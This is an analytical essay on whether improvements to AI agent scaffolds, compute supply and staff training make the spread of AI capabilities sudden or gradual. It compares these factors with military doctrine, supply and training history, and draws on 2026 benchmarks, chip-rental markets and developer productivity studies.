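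The researchers then added components used in published scaffolds, but found no significant gain. They tried four rules for deciding which earlier solution to build on, or whether to start afresh. Over 24 hours, the largest difference between any two rules was 2.7 percentile points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +6.6. A single long session in which the model chose what to try next won more medals than any of the four. With GLM 5.2, this session earned a medal in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best published scaffold they tested.

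Brilliantov and colleagues found no gain from coordination, although the comparison with doctrine would suggest a large one. In a set of 14 competitions, one agent working alone won medals 55.7% of the time, three agents working in parallel won them 52.4% of the time, and three that could also send each other messages won them 33.3% of the time. The communicating agents did worse partly because they chose the wrong solutions to submit, and would have reached 53.0% if they had always entered their best one. They had only a simple message system and shared one machine, so this was a poor test of good doctrine, but it does show that adding agents and letting them talk is not enough to improve results.

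The lack of a significant gain does not rule out a useful improvement, since the interval reaches +6.6. The researchers may also have tuned their own simple scaffold better than its rivals, a possibility they acknowledge and tried to reduce.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found that changing the scaffold had small effects in programming too. They repaired or removed 480 flawed tasks in an older set of 731, then ran three models with each of three scaffolds on the remaining 642. One scaffold offered only a command line, and the other two added tools for reading, searching and editing files. GLM-5.3 solved between 95.6% and 96.6% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold, and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%. Only the weaker Inkling's score varied much, from 84.1% to 91.6%.

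The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Almost all the rest was variation from run to run. A scaffold can explain little of the variance and still be useful, because the outcome of a single attempt is partly luck. If one scaffold succeeded 50% of the time and another 60%, the choice between them would explain only about 1% of the variance, although many users would pay for those ten points. The pass rates are better evidence. The scaffold made little difference to those of the two stronger models, but they were so close to 100% that no scaffold could have raised them much.

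### Why the results differ

Restoring a basic ability brings a large gain. For example, a text-only model cannot run code, and a model that loses its reasoning after every action has to work out the game again from its notes. But every scaffold in Dan and colleagues' comparison could already run commands, so the extra tools only refined what the model could do.

This distinction weakens the parallel with 1940. Access to files and a lasting memory resemble equipment, such as a radio added to a tank that had none. Rules for dividing work, choosing what to try and passing messages are closer to doctrine, and they added little in the matched experiments. The main exception is the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where checking and recovery procedures helped produce gains of 8.5 to 13 points. But their minimal scaffold was deliberately poor, and their models still failed a third or more of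 the tasks, which left more to gain.

The choice of models and scaffolds can reverse which of the two matters more. In the same experiment, the variance between scaffolds averaged 7.8 times the variance between models. The same calculation on the nine pass rates from Dan and colleagues gives a ratio of about 0.2. Most of that reversal comes from including Inkling, which is clearly weaker than the other two models. Without it, the differences between models and between scaffolds are both about the size of the noise.

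Weaker models also seem to need more help. Brilliantov and colleagues found a partial exception to their result in the small Gemma 4 model, which did better on average with an elaborate scaffold than in a plain session. The intervals for its medal rate in the two setups overlap, so this evidence is only suggestive.

A model's score also depends on how well the scaffold suits it. In *AgencyBench*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 in three scaffolds. It scored 50.8 in their own, 71.3 in one from its developer, Anthropic, and 47.1 in OpenAI's. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points from moving to its developer's scaffold, so the benefit of a developer's own scaffold can be large or negligible. The comparison used only ten scenarios.

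*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from other companies in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 98 scientific tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15 points higher in Codex. Averaged over all four models, the two scaffolds scored 37.1 and 37.2, so neither was better in general. A developer who copied one because it had helped a rival's model could easily make their own model perform worse.

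The size of these effects also depends on the test, so no single figure can describe how much a scaffold adds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks and estimated how similar the rankings of the same models would be under two scaffolds. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another.

### Whether later models absorb the gain

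A scaffold's gain may also be temporary, if later training teaches the model to do the same things unaided. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the defining theme of that year was the refinement loop, in which a program repeatedly revises its solution to one task using feedback. Some of these loops ran in software around commercial models. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) report that developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and recovery into the model itself. They expect the scaffold to remain but its share of the work to change.

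Brilliantov and colleagues found signs of this in the records of their long sessions. The models built one general solution, then kept revising it and reusing earlier code. Late in the run they tried to raise the score further with techniques such as combining several predictors. Older scaffolds had made models search in this way. The researchers conclude that training for coding work has replaced much of what the scaffolds supplied.

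The two programming experiments fit that conclusion. GLM-5.1's scores differed by 13 points between scaffolds, while those of its successor, GLM-5.3, differed by 1 point. For Kimi, the difference fell from 8.5 points with K2.6 to 1.7 with K3. But the tasks and scaffolds changed along with the models, and the newer models scored near the top of the scale, so absorption is only one possible explanation.

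Training can also make a scaffold more valuable. In Brilliantov and colleagues' tests, the finished DeepSeek V4 models gained more from the coding environment than the preview versions did. Davidson and colleagues noticed in 2023 that many improvements work only once a model is large enough.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that better models will still need scaffolds, because a model receives only the information its scaffold passes on and cannot recover from an error that never reaches it. They add that as models improved, developers redesigned their scaffolds rather than removing them. One team used an automated method to improve a scaffold for GPT-5.4 and raised its score on a test of command-line work from 69.7% to 77.0%.

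Their argument is convincing about access, because no amount of training lets an invoice checker read an order book it isn't connected to. It is less convincing about procedure, because a model with a command line can write its own notes, run its own tests and try again. The ARC-AGI-3 scores support the same distinction. The scaffold that kept the model's reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about 30 points and the much stronger Astra's by 37, so the newer model still needed memory.

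Where absorption happens, it changes when users get the gain. A company can buy a model already trained to check its work, whereas no army can buy a tank with the doctrine built in. If two of the 100 equal adopters build a good scaffold each month, 24 have the gain after a year. If a new model then provides the same gain without the scaffold, and the other 76 switch to it within a month, sharpness on a monthly count is 76%, compared with 2% without the new model.

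The date of the jump depends on the metric. The best recorded scores rise when somebody builds the first good scaffold, and the model release may not raise them further. The amount typical users get done rises mainly with the release. The jump would be smaller if developers released models often and each one included only part of the gain, or if users were slow to switch.

A scaffold's advantage can be short-lived. OpenAI published its method for improving Sol's performance on 29 July 2026. Five weeks later, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard scaffold, compared with the 38.3% Sol had reached with OpenAI's special scaffold. This is one case from one developer, and it shows a better model outscoring an older model with a special scaffold, rather than a model learning to do what the scaffold did.

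### An experiment that would settle it

The comparison of preview and finished DeepSeek V4 models by Brilliantov and colleagues is a start, but it covers only one step between versions and two set-ups, text alone and a coding environment. A proper test would take four or five consecutive releases from each of several developers and run each model with text alone, then with a command line, then with lasting memory, and finally with a full system for planning, search and checking. Each combination of model and set-up would get the same time and inference compute, and several attempts at each task. The tasks would have to be new, so that they were absent from every model's training data, and hard enough that the best combinations still failed about half of them.

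The full scaffold would need two versions, one kept as it was for the oldest model and one that engineers would retune for each release. An outdated scaffold can hinder a newer model, and its shrinking gain would then look like absorption.

If models learn a scaffold's procedures in training, the retuned scaffold should add less over a plain command line with each release, and a new model with only the command line should soon match its predecessor with the full scaffold. If the gain holds steady or grows, Zhang, Xu and colleagues are right that better models do not replace scaffolds. Researchers could also count the months between a scaffold first reaching a given score and a plain model first reaching it. This would measure the step in time, as AI Impacts does for other technologies.

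Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a simpler test of their thesis. The thesis would fail if models of comparable ability varied more than scaffolds did. The result would depend heavily on which scaffolds the researchers chose. Hardy and colleagues estimate that, with as few scaffolds as current benchmarks use, even adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by only about 0.1 on their scale. Money for more tasks would be better spent on testing a wider range of scaffolds.

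## Copying, supply and the cost of running more copies

A better scaffold changes little until people can use it. Software seems much easier to expand than an army because a program costs almost nothing to copy. But every task that a copy carries out occupies chips and uses electricity, so the phrase "near-zero copying cost" conflates the costs of writing an integration, copying it and running each copy. An army faces similar costs when it designs a new kind of formation, raises more of them and keeps them supplied.

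### Writing, copying and running

Writing a scaffold can take little work. Dan and colleagues tested mini-swe-agent, a command-line scaffold that its developers describe as a 100-line agent, and with strong models it did about as well as two scaffolds with extra tools. An integration for a hospital or a bank takes longer to write, and it depends on a model that costs far more to train. The German concept of armoured warfare took about twenty years to develop. A developer or an army does this work once, however many copies of the software it runs or units it fields.

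Armies and software integrations differ most in how they are copied. Germany formed three panzer divisions in 1935 and had ten by May 1940, four of them converted from existing light divisions. Each new division needed its own soldiers and vehicles, more than ten thousand soldiers and a few thousand vehicles, including roughly 150 to 350 tanks. After the victory in France, Germany roughly doubled the number of panzer divisions within about a year, largely by giving each one fewer tanks, because it could copy the organisation faster than it could build the equipment.

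A developer can send a new scaffold to a million machines in an hour, but it may not run on some of them. In tests by Dan and colleagues, two of the three scaffolds would not install on some systems until the researchers patched the older software on those systems. In 13 of 5,778 attempts, an agent rebuilt a component with the scaffold's own version of a program, and the component then crashed the grading software. Fixing such faults costs much less than replacing a missing tank, because one repair can go to every machine with the same problem.

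Running the copies is the expensive part. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains that a trained model uses computing power each time someone asks it a question. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* adds that this demand grows with every user and query. The provider bears most of what Horowitz calls the financial intensity.

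Providers have to secure most of their capacity in advance. *The finances of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the upfront cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion and its annual operating cost at $0.9 billion. An army with spare fuel can drive its tanks further the same week, but a provider whose chips are all busy cannot run more tasks by buying more electricity.

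| Cost | Army formation | AI integration |
|---|---|---|
| Once | Working out the doctrine and designing the units | Writing and testing the scaffold, on top of training the model |
| For each copy | Soldiers, vehicles and training | Almost nothing for the file, though customers still have to connect it |
| For use | Fuel, ammunition and spare parts, plus food and pay even when idle | Chips and electricity for every task, and almost nothing for a copy nobody is using |

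### Keeping a division supplied

The number of lorries a division needs depends on how far it is from its depots:

*lorries needed = supplies per day × days per round trip ÷ load per lorry*

Suppose a division uses 300 tonnes of fuel, ammunition and food a day, and each lorry carries three tonnes. If the round trip takes one day, 100 lorries can supply it. If the division advances until the trip takes four days, it needs 400 lorries, and the extra lorries also burn fuel. An army that advances quickly may therefore have to stop because its lorries can't deliver enough. In late August 1944, the American Third Army halted its pursuit across France for lack of fuel, although the Allies had plenty in Normandy.

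An AI provider can serve users on another continent from one data centre almost as easily as users nearby. It is limited instead by how many tasks its chips can run at one time.

An army can stockpile fuel and shells for months and use them in a few weeks, which helps to concentrate its effects. Computing power cannot be stored, so if a chip sits idle in April, its owner cannot use the lost hours in May. At most, the owner can fill a quiet month with work that would otherwise have come later, such as training the next model.

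### How many tasks the chips can run

For an AI integration, the basic relation involves inference compute, the computing power that goes into running trained models:

*tasks run per day = available inference compute per day ÷ compute per task*

Providers often count use in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Suppose a provider can process a trillion tokens a day and its invoice checker uses 250,000 tokens per task. The provider can then run four million tasks a day. The developer now writes a scaffold that checks each result and tries again after an error. Every user receives it within an hour, but it uses a million tokens per task, so the provider can run only one million tasks a day.

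The total amount of successful work may even fall. If the old scaffold succeeded half the time and the new one succeeds 80% of the time, daily successes drop from two million to 800,000. Users would want the new scaffold only for tasks where a failure would have serious consequences, or that the old one could not do at all.

The example assumes that the provider's chips were already fully busy. More generally, let *u* be the share of capacity in use before the change and *k* the factor by which compute per task rises. If users want to run the same number of tasks as before, then

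*share of tasks the new scaffold can handle at once = 1 ÷ (u × k)*, up to a maximum of 100%.

If all the capacity had been in use before a fourfold rise, the share would be 25%. If half had been idle, it would be 50%, and if three quarters had been idle, every user could switch at once.

The waiting time depends on how fast capacity grows. If it grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the world, the provider in the example could run half of the original four million tasks with the new scaffold after about seven months, and all of them after nearly fourteen. Counting each task equally, a little over a quarter of the effect would arrive in the first month, compared with all of it if the provider had enough idle chips.

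Dan and colleagues measured a difference of this kind. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. At those rates, a trillion tokens a day would yield about 770,000 solved tasks with Pi and 385,000 with mini-swe-agent. The choice of scaffold hardly affected Kimi's pass rate, but it could double the number of solved tasks a provider could sell.

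The saving did not carry over to GLM-5.3, which used 3.5 to 3.7 million tokens per solved task in every scaffold. A more capable scaffold does not have to use more tokens, though. For each model and scaffold, the typical failed run wrote 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the typical successful one, because failing agents kept going. A scaffold that turned some of those failures into early successes could both raise the score and free up chips. Agents like those in the survey by Davidson and colleagues are at the other extreme, needing about 80 times the inference compute.

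Counting tokens gives only a rough measure of compute, since a token takes more chip time when the model has a long record of earlier text to process. The calculations in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) show why. A model first processes the whole input in parallel, which mainly takes arithmetic. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips have to read the stored record from memory again for each token, so the same chips can serve fewer users as the record grows.

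Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second 3.4 million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6. The total was 20 billion with 8,000 tokens of input per request, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000, a fortyfold drop from the shortest input to the longest. A lasting memory of the kind that helped models on ARC-AGI-3 could therefore use up a lot of capacity, unless the scaffold condenses old records as the Provider Adapter does. The drop in output is probably smaller in practice, because Epoch AI treated every request as separate, whereas providers can reuse the results of processing repeated text.

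### Shortage in 2026

The sudden success of Claude Code, Anthropic's integration for programmers, left the company short of computing power in early 2026 and contributed to frequent outages, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Anthropic restricted paying customers' use with message caps, time limits and tighter restrictions at peak hours. In May it rented more than 220,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run most large models) from Elon Musk's company SpaceX. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) reports that it then doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits and removed the peak-hour reductions.

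Customers could do more because Anthropic had more chips, without any new model or scaffold. This is good evidence that supply had been limiting use, though it doesn't show by how much. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans attributes the shortage of early 2026 to sudden demand for AI in software development, so one successful kind of integration was apparently enough to strain the market.

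The relief came quickly because the data centre, Colossus 1, already existed. Tom's Hardware notes that new data centres can take years to build and that electricity, transformers and land are scarce. World capacity therefore grows fairly steadily, but one company's capacity can jump when it takes over another company's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic are well placed to do this because, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* points out, they rent nearly all of their hardware.

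In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while supply capacity was growing 3.4-fold. It based the demand trend on tokens processed by Google and by all providers together. To estimate the level of demand, it supposed that every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple. Demand would then be between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, while the Blackwell chips could generate 6 billion at the input length typical of such work.

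If both growth rates held, the high estimate of demand would overtake that supply in four to five months and the low estimate in a little over three years. The range is wide because the evidence is indirect, so Epoch AI's figures make a shortage plausible but can't be used to predict when it would start. The count leaves out about 60% of the world's AI computing power, nobody knows how much of the recent growth came from small, cheap models, and improving software keeps reducing the cost of a given result.

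The laboratories have spent heavily to keep up. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. These sums pay for research and training as well as serving customers, so they overstate the growth in capacity for running integrations. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that computing was getting cheaper but usage was rising faster, so total spending was rising.

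By October, buyers were paying more and committing for longer. The Wall Street Journal cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that the rent for Nvidia's older H100 chips on a one-year contract had risen 60% in a year. Cloud companies were asking for contracts of several years, often with as much as 30% paid upfront. Some start-ups turned to unreliable suppliers because they could find no others.

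### Signs of easing in November

In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a "sudden overhang of supply". A Chinese-language account of that report, NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, gives the details. One executive said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% in a few weeks. Another had negotiated leases at up to 20% below October's average. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% to buy. The hourly rent for Nvidia's B200 chip fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, then recovered slightly.

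SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX had cut its asking price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12. It also said that Anthropic might not renew a lease on about 50,000 older chips, according to IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026). CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) notes that neither company had confirmed this, and quotes New Street Research, which thinks SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices close to what large customers already paid.

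Musk replied that Anthropic would very likely keep renting and wanted more capacity. He also said small deployments were getting cheaper, tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, and SpaceX's average rent per GPU was rising, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an obvious interest in saying this, but his account is consistent with the price cuts.

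Prices were falling, but renting a B200 still cost 48% more than in late August, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Part of the new supply may have come from American restrictions that stopped Chinese companies using advanced chips in South-East Asia, freeing those chips for other users. A few weeks of quotations in a market of mostly private contracts cannot show whether the shortage is ending, but they do show that more idle chips could be available to run an integration released in December than one released in October. The same improvement could therefore have a sharper effect simply because it came later.

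### When copying makes a jump sharper

The essay *Counting AGIs*, on the forum LessWrong, opens with an argument from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that favours very sharp jumps in supply. When a developer finishes training a model, the chips that trained it become free, and he expects them to be enough to run millions of copies. Colossus 1 is an example of such a switch, because Musk's AI company used it for its own Grok models before Anthropic rented it to serve customers. But a developer that turns its training chips over to customers delays its next model. If Musk is right that the tightly connected clusters needed for training are getting more expensive, avoiding that delay is getting more expensive too.

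The supply of memory chips limits how many copies can run. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. If all the frontier agents went to the world's 30 million or so software engineers, each engineer would have between one and six. That is enough for a sharp jump in one occupation, but not in every office at the same time unless smaller models can do the work.

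Scarce copies go to the users who pay the most, so the effect can still be sudden and large, but on fewer tasks. Suppose the million most valued tasks in the earlier example account for 70% of the total benefit. If the provider sells its capacity to the highest bidders, at least 70% of the benefit arrives in the first month, though only a quarter of the tasks are running. Epoch AI expects something similar in a shortage: the largest models would go to valuable work such as programming, and everyday users would move to cheaper ones.

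A laboratory can also put its own staff ahead of its customers. Spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month, according to an October item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. World inference capacity takes about seven months to double, but a small group's usage can grow faster for a while if the group takes a larger share of that capacity. This supports Aschenbrenner's expectation of a sharp effect inside AI research, although researchers compete for chips too. The Wall Street Journal reports that Google cut one well-known researcher's allocation in favour of another project, and he left soon afterwards.

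Whether anyone foresaw the jump also matters. An army that plans an offensive can build up supplies beforehand, and a developer that expects a scaffold to succeed can rent chips before the release. When success is unexpected, the chips are more likely to be busy, because idle capacity is expensive. The head of Instinct, a fast-growing AI assistant, has described wondering whether to buy enough computing power for 100 million users before he has them. The leases could ruin the company if those users never come.

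If we consider only supply, free copying should make a jump sharper when the new integration needs about as much compute per task as the old one, or when its provider has spare chips. When the integration needs several times as much compute and many people want it at once, chips, power and price should spread the jump over a longer period. Programming agents in early 2026 fit the second case. An invoice checker that uses few tokens fits it less well, because a provider could probably supply it to every customer even in a shortage.

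Providers' records could settle how much supply matters. For each of a series of scaffold releases, researchers would need the compute per task, the share of chips in use just before the release, the price, and how many tasks users completed and the provider delayed or refused each day. If limited supply spreads out the effects of a release, use should climb faster after releases made when chips are idle than after similar releases made when none are. Use should also jump when a provider adds chips without changing the software, as Anthropic did in May. If use climbs just as slowly when chips are idle, the delay must come from the users.

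## Training people and preparing organisations

Users have to learn to work with a new integration, and their organisations may have to change to accommodate it. Armies face a severe form of this problem, because they cannot use a new weapon well until enough people have learned to fight with it.

### Archers, musketeers and carrier pilots

In an army, each soldier has to learn the weapon, and each unit has to practise with its current members. When soldiers die or go home, the army loses their skill and has to train recruits from the beginning.

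Krepinevich notes in The National Interest that a competent archer took years to train, and that England built up its pool of archers over decades of war against the Scots and Welsh. The musket took far less time to learn. Muskets that could pierce plate armour at a hundred metres appeared in the 1550s, and the English replaced the longbow with firearms in the following decade.

But muskets were slow to reload. In the 1590s the Dutch began drawing up their musketeers in long lines, so that one rank could fire while the others stepped back to reload. The ranks had to move together under fire, which took considerable drill. So although the musket shortened each soldier's training, the unit had more to practise. Armies could raise musketeers quickly, but it took some forty years to find the formation that used them best.

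When the Pacific War began, the average Japanese navy pilot had flown 650 hours before entering combat, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946), which drew on Japanese records and interviews with surviving commanders. Japan lost most of these experienced pilots in the first year and a half. By the surrender, its pilots averaged just over 100 hours, compared with 600 for American pilots.

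Japan replaced aircraft much more easily than trained aircrews. Monthly production rose from an average of 642 planes early in the war to a peak of 2,572 in September 1944. Japan also built or converted 17 more aircraft carriers, but it kept its carriers out of battle until 1944 because it had lost their trained air groups and needed time to train new ones. It then lost seven carriers in that year's battles and achieved little.

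The fall in flying hours does not measure how long a pilot takes to learn, because a shortage of aviation fuel also reduced Japanese training and the United States took more care to protect and replace its pilots. The idle carriers are better evidence, because the United States Strategic Bombing Survey attributes their absence directly to the loss of the air groups and the time needed to train new ones.

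An army short of training time can also choose a way of fighting that needs less training. Japan's suicide attacks, which began in October 1944, required little skill from a pilot once he was past the defences. Of 2,550 such missions, 475 hit a ship or came close enough to damage one.

### Waiting for promotions

Training also depends on what an army rewards. In *Winning the Next War*, the political scientist Stephen Rosen (1994) argues that armed forces can move beyond the methods of the last war, but that in peacetime this change has to come through officers' careers. Respected senior officers form a new theory of how their service will win, turn it into tasks that other officers must master, and create a path to promotion for those who practise them, according to a summary of the book.

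Without a path to promotion, a young officer who specialises in the new weapon may never reach high rank, and ambitious officers will avoid that specialism. Small Wars Journal (2025) contrasts Rosen's account with Barry Posen's theory, in which mavericks help overcome military inertia. In Rosen's account, a brilliant outsider achieves little unless the service changes whom it promotes. Since armies rarely hire generals from outside, they may have to wait for junior officers to rise.

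The U.S. Naval Institute's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014) describes Rosen's main naval example, in which Rear Admiral William Moffett, a battleship officer, became the first head of the American navy's Bureau of Aeronautics and fought to give aviators a place in the officer corps. Rosen counts 24 years from 1919, when the navy's General Board first considered aviation, to 1943, when the navy published a settled carrier doctrine, PAC-10.

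The choice of end date makes the change look slower than it was. Carriers decided the Battle of Midway in June 1942, so the navy got useful results from them in less than 24 years. Rosen also chose unusually large changes, and he treats wartime innovation as a separate process with different causes.

A company can shorten this wait by hiring a manager who has already run a department with AI, but existing managers may resist if their pay or standing depends on how many people they supervise. Based on Rosen's argument, we should expect slow adoption wherever employees who use an integration well gain nothing from it.

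### What every copy can share

Much of this training is unnecessary in software. If the developer of the invoice checker adds an instruction to compare the bank details on each invoice with those on the supplier's previous one, every copy can follow it from the next invoice onward. The same is true of a tool definition, a short description for the model of what a tool does and what information it needs.

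Copies can also share procedures. If one agent finds, after several failures, how to read a supplier's confusing bills, the scaffold can save the steps that worked and give them to the others. An army would have to teach the same lesson to every new group of recruits.

Mistakes spread just as easily, so one bad instruction can reach every customer. If a procedure learned from one company's invoices contains confidential details, the developer cannot pass it to other customers without permission.

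Agents may still need something like unit training, since messaging alone did not help them in tests by Brilliantov and colleagues. But once a developer finds a good way for agents to cooperate, it can give it to every team of copies without training each team separately.

### What people still have to learn

Employees have to learn when to rely on the integration. A clerk who rechecks every invoice saves little time, but one who never checks will eventually pay a false bill. To know which invoices to check, the clerk needs experience of where the software makes mistakes, and a new version may make different ones.

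Managers must decide who handles the doubtful cases and what the clerks do with the time they save. Someone must also give each new copy of the integration access to the company's accounts and accept liability for wrong payments, much as a Pentagon official must authorise software before it runs on military networks.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how long this preparation takes. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to review and merge into the main program. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineers' output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

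The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company paid for the tools without limits on users or tokens, so its budget did not limit the developers. Yet output barely changed when the announcement came, and the company took ten months to reach its target.

To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that person first used it. They then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. The comparison covered 564 developers, 113 of whom never adopted the tools. In the researchers' preferred model, output rose by about 12% on adoption and kept rising with use, reaching 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. A separate month-by-month estimate put output at 1.51 times its earlier level after three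 months and 1.99 times after nine.

The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it. Estimates of the average effect of adoption from two more cautious methods were only about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level.

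The slow rise looks like people learning to use AI, but better models could also have caused it. Three new models came out during the study, and He and colleagues could not separate their effects from those of growing experience. In their test, a made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) favour the explanation that the models improved. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gain settled while the underlying model changed little, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Developers who adopted an autocomplete tool in 2022, before its model received any important update, showed no such later rise.

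This weakens the case for a long period of user training, though it does not rule one out. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, so there is much less to learn than with an agent that can take over a whole task. People who have already learned to delegate may also gain more from a stronger model. Predictions of adoption lags depend heavily on which explanation is right, because a new user gets a better model immediately but has to build up experience.

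### How one slow step limits the gain

Learning to use an integration well may bring little benefit if another part of the work stays the same. For example, if a clerk spends eight minutes checking an invoice and a manager spends two minutes approving it, an integration that makes checking ten times faster cuts the total from 10 minutes to 2.8, making the whole process about 3.6 times faster. Even if checking took no time, the process would be only five times faster.

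More generally, let *s* be the share of the original time that goes to the unchanged step, and *k* the factor by which everything else speeds up:

*overall gain = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)*

The gain stays below 1 ÷ *s*, however large *k* becomes. Making checking ten times faster and halving the approval time would raise the gain to about 5.6 times, more than instant checking alone could achieve. If the manager was already busy all day, faster checking would only lengthen the manager's queue. Similarly, Japan's new carriers were of little use without trained air groups.

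Demirer and colleagues looked for such a limit among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, then compared changes in their output. They did this for autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that carry out assigned tasks alone.

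Together, the three kinds of tool raised the number of commits, or saved sets of code changes, by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases, the packaged versions users can install, rose by only 30%. The 180% figure may be somewhat too high, because developers often adopt new tools when they are busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, also made 23% more commits in the long run.

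The figure for releases may be too low. Agents working alone could not publish a release, so the study could not measure their effect on releases and left it out of the figure. The study also measured output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, and some projects take longer to reach a release.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of six stages, from lines of code through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases. If one stage produces *A* times as much as before and human effort at the next stage stays the same, then

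*gain at the next stage = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1 ÷ ρ)*, where *ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ*

Here *θ* is the weight of the earlier stage's output in the later one. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. When *σ* is zero, extra code cannot make up for any of the shortage, and code and human effort must be used in fixed proportions.

The values that best fit the autocomplete results are 0.75 for *θ* and 0.25 for *σ*, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. With those values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%. Applying the formula to all five later stages gives a maximum increase in releases of about 9%.

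The researchers call this exercise suggestive, since it fits two numbers to a few averages and assumes that every stage works alike. It still helps to explain why agents do better than autocomplete. Agents working alongside developers raised releases by 20%, about twice the limit for tools that only supply code. This may be because agents also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests.

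Human review was the slow stage at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Pull requests written with AI also took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to merging.

The company kept merging changes by having people review less. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But faults can stay hidden for longer than the study lasted, and counting merged pull requests cannot detect them.

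*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a related pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that had no trace of AI, but fewer than 30% of those from "fleet operators", the heaviest users of automation. However, the heavy users are unusual in other ways, since their review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written pull requests.

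The final limit may lie outside the organisation. Demirer and colleagues report that Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new applications a month before the rapid growth of 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise. The additional applications may be poor, or people may not have time to find and try them.

### Whether an agent can adapt the organisation

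A sufficiently able agent might remove these limits itself, which is what people who expect a drop-in worker hope for. Agents have begun to do some of this. At the software company, AI review overtook human review within months of the announcement, and the agents that Demirer and colleagues studied already submit their own pull requests.

Old systems remained harder to change. At the company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that was not statistically significant. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. Still, an agent that could adapt to any organisation should have done better with the old code.

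An agent can prepare a request for access to the accounts, but somebody with authority has to grant it. Even if a company delegated that decision to another agent, it would still have to decide in advance which errors it was willing to be liable for.

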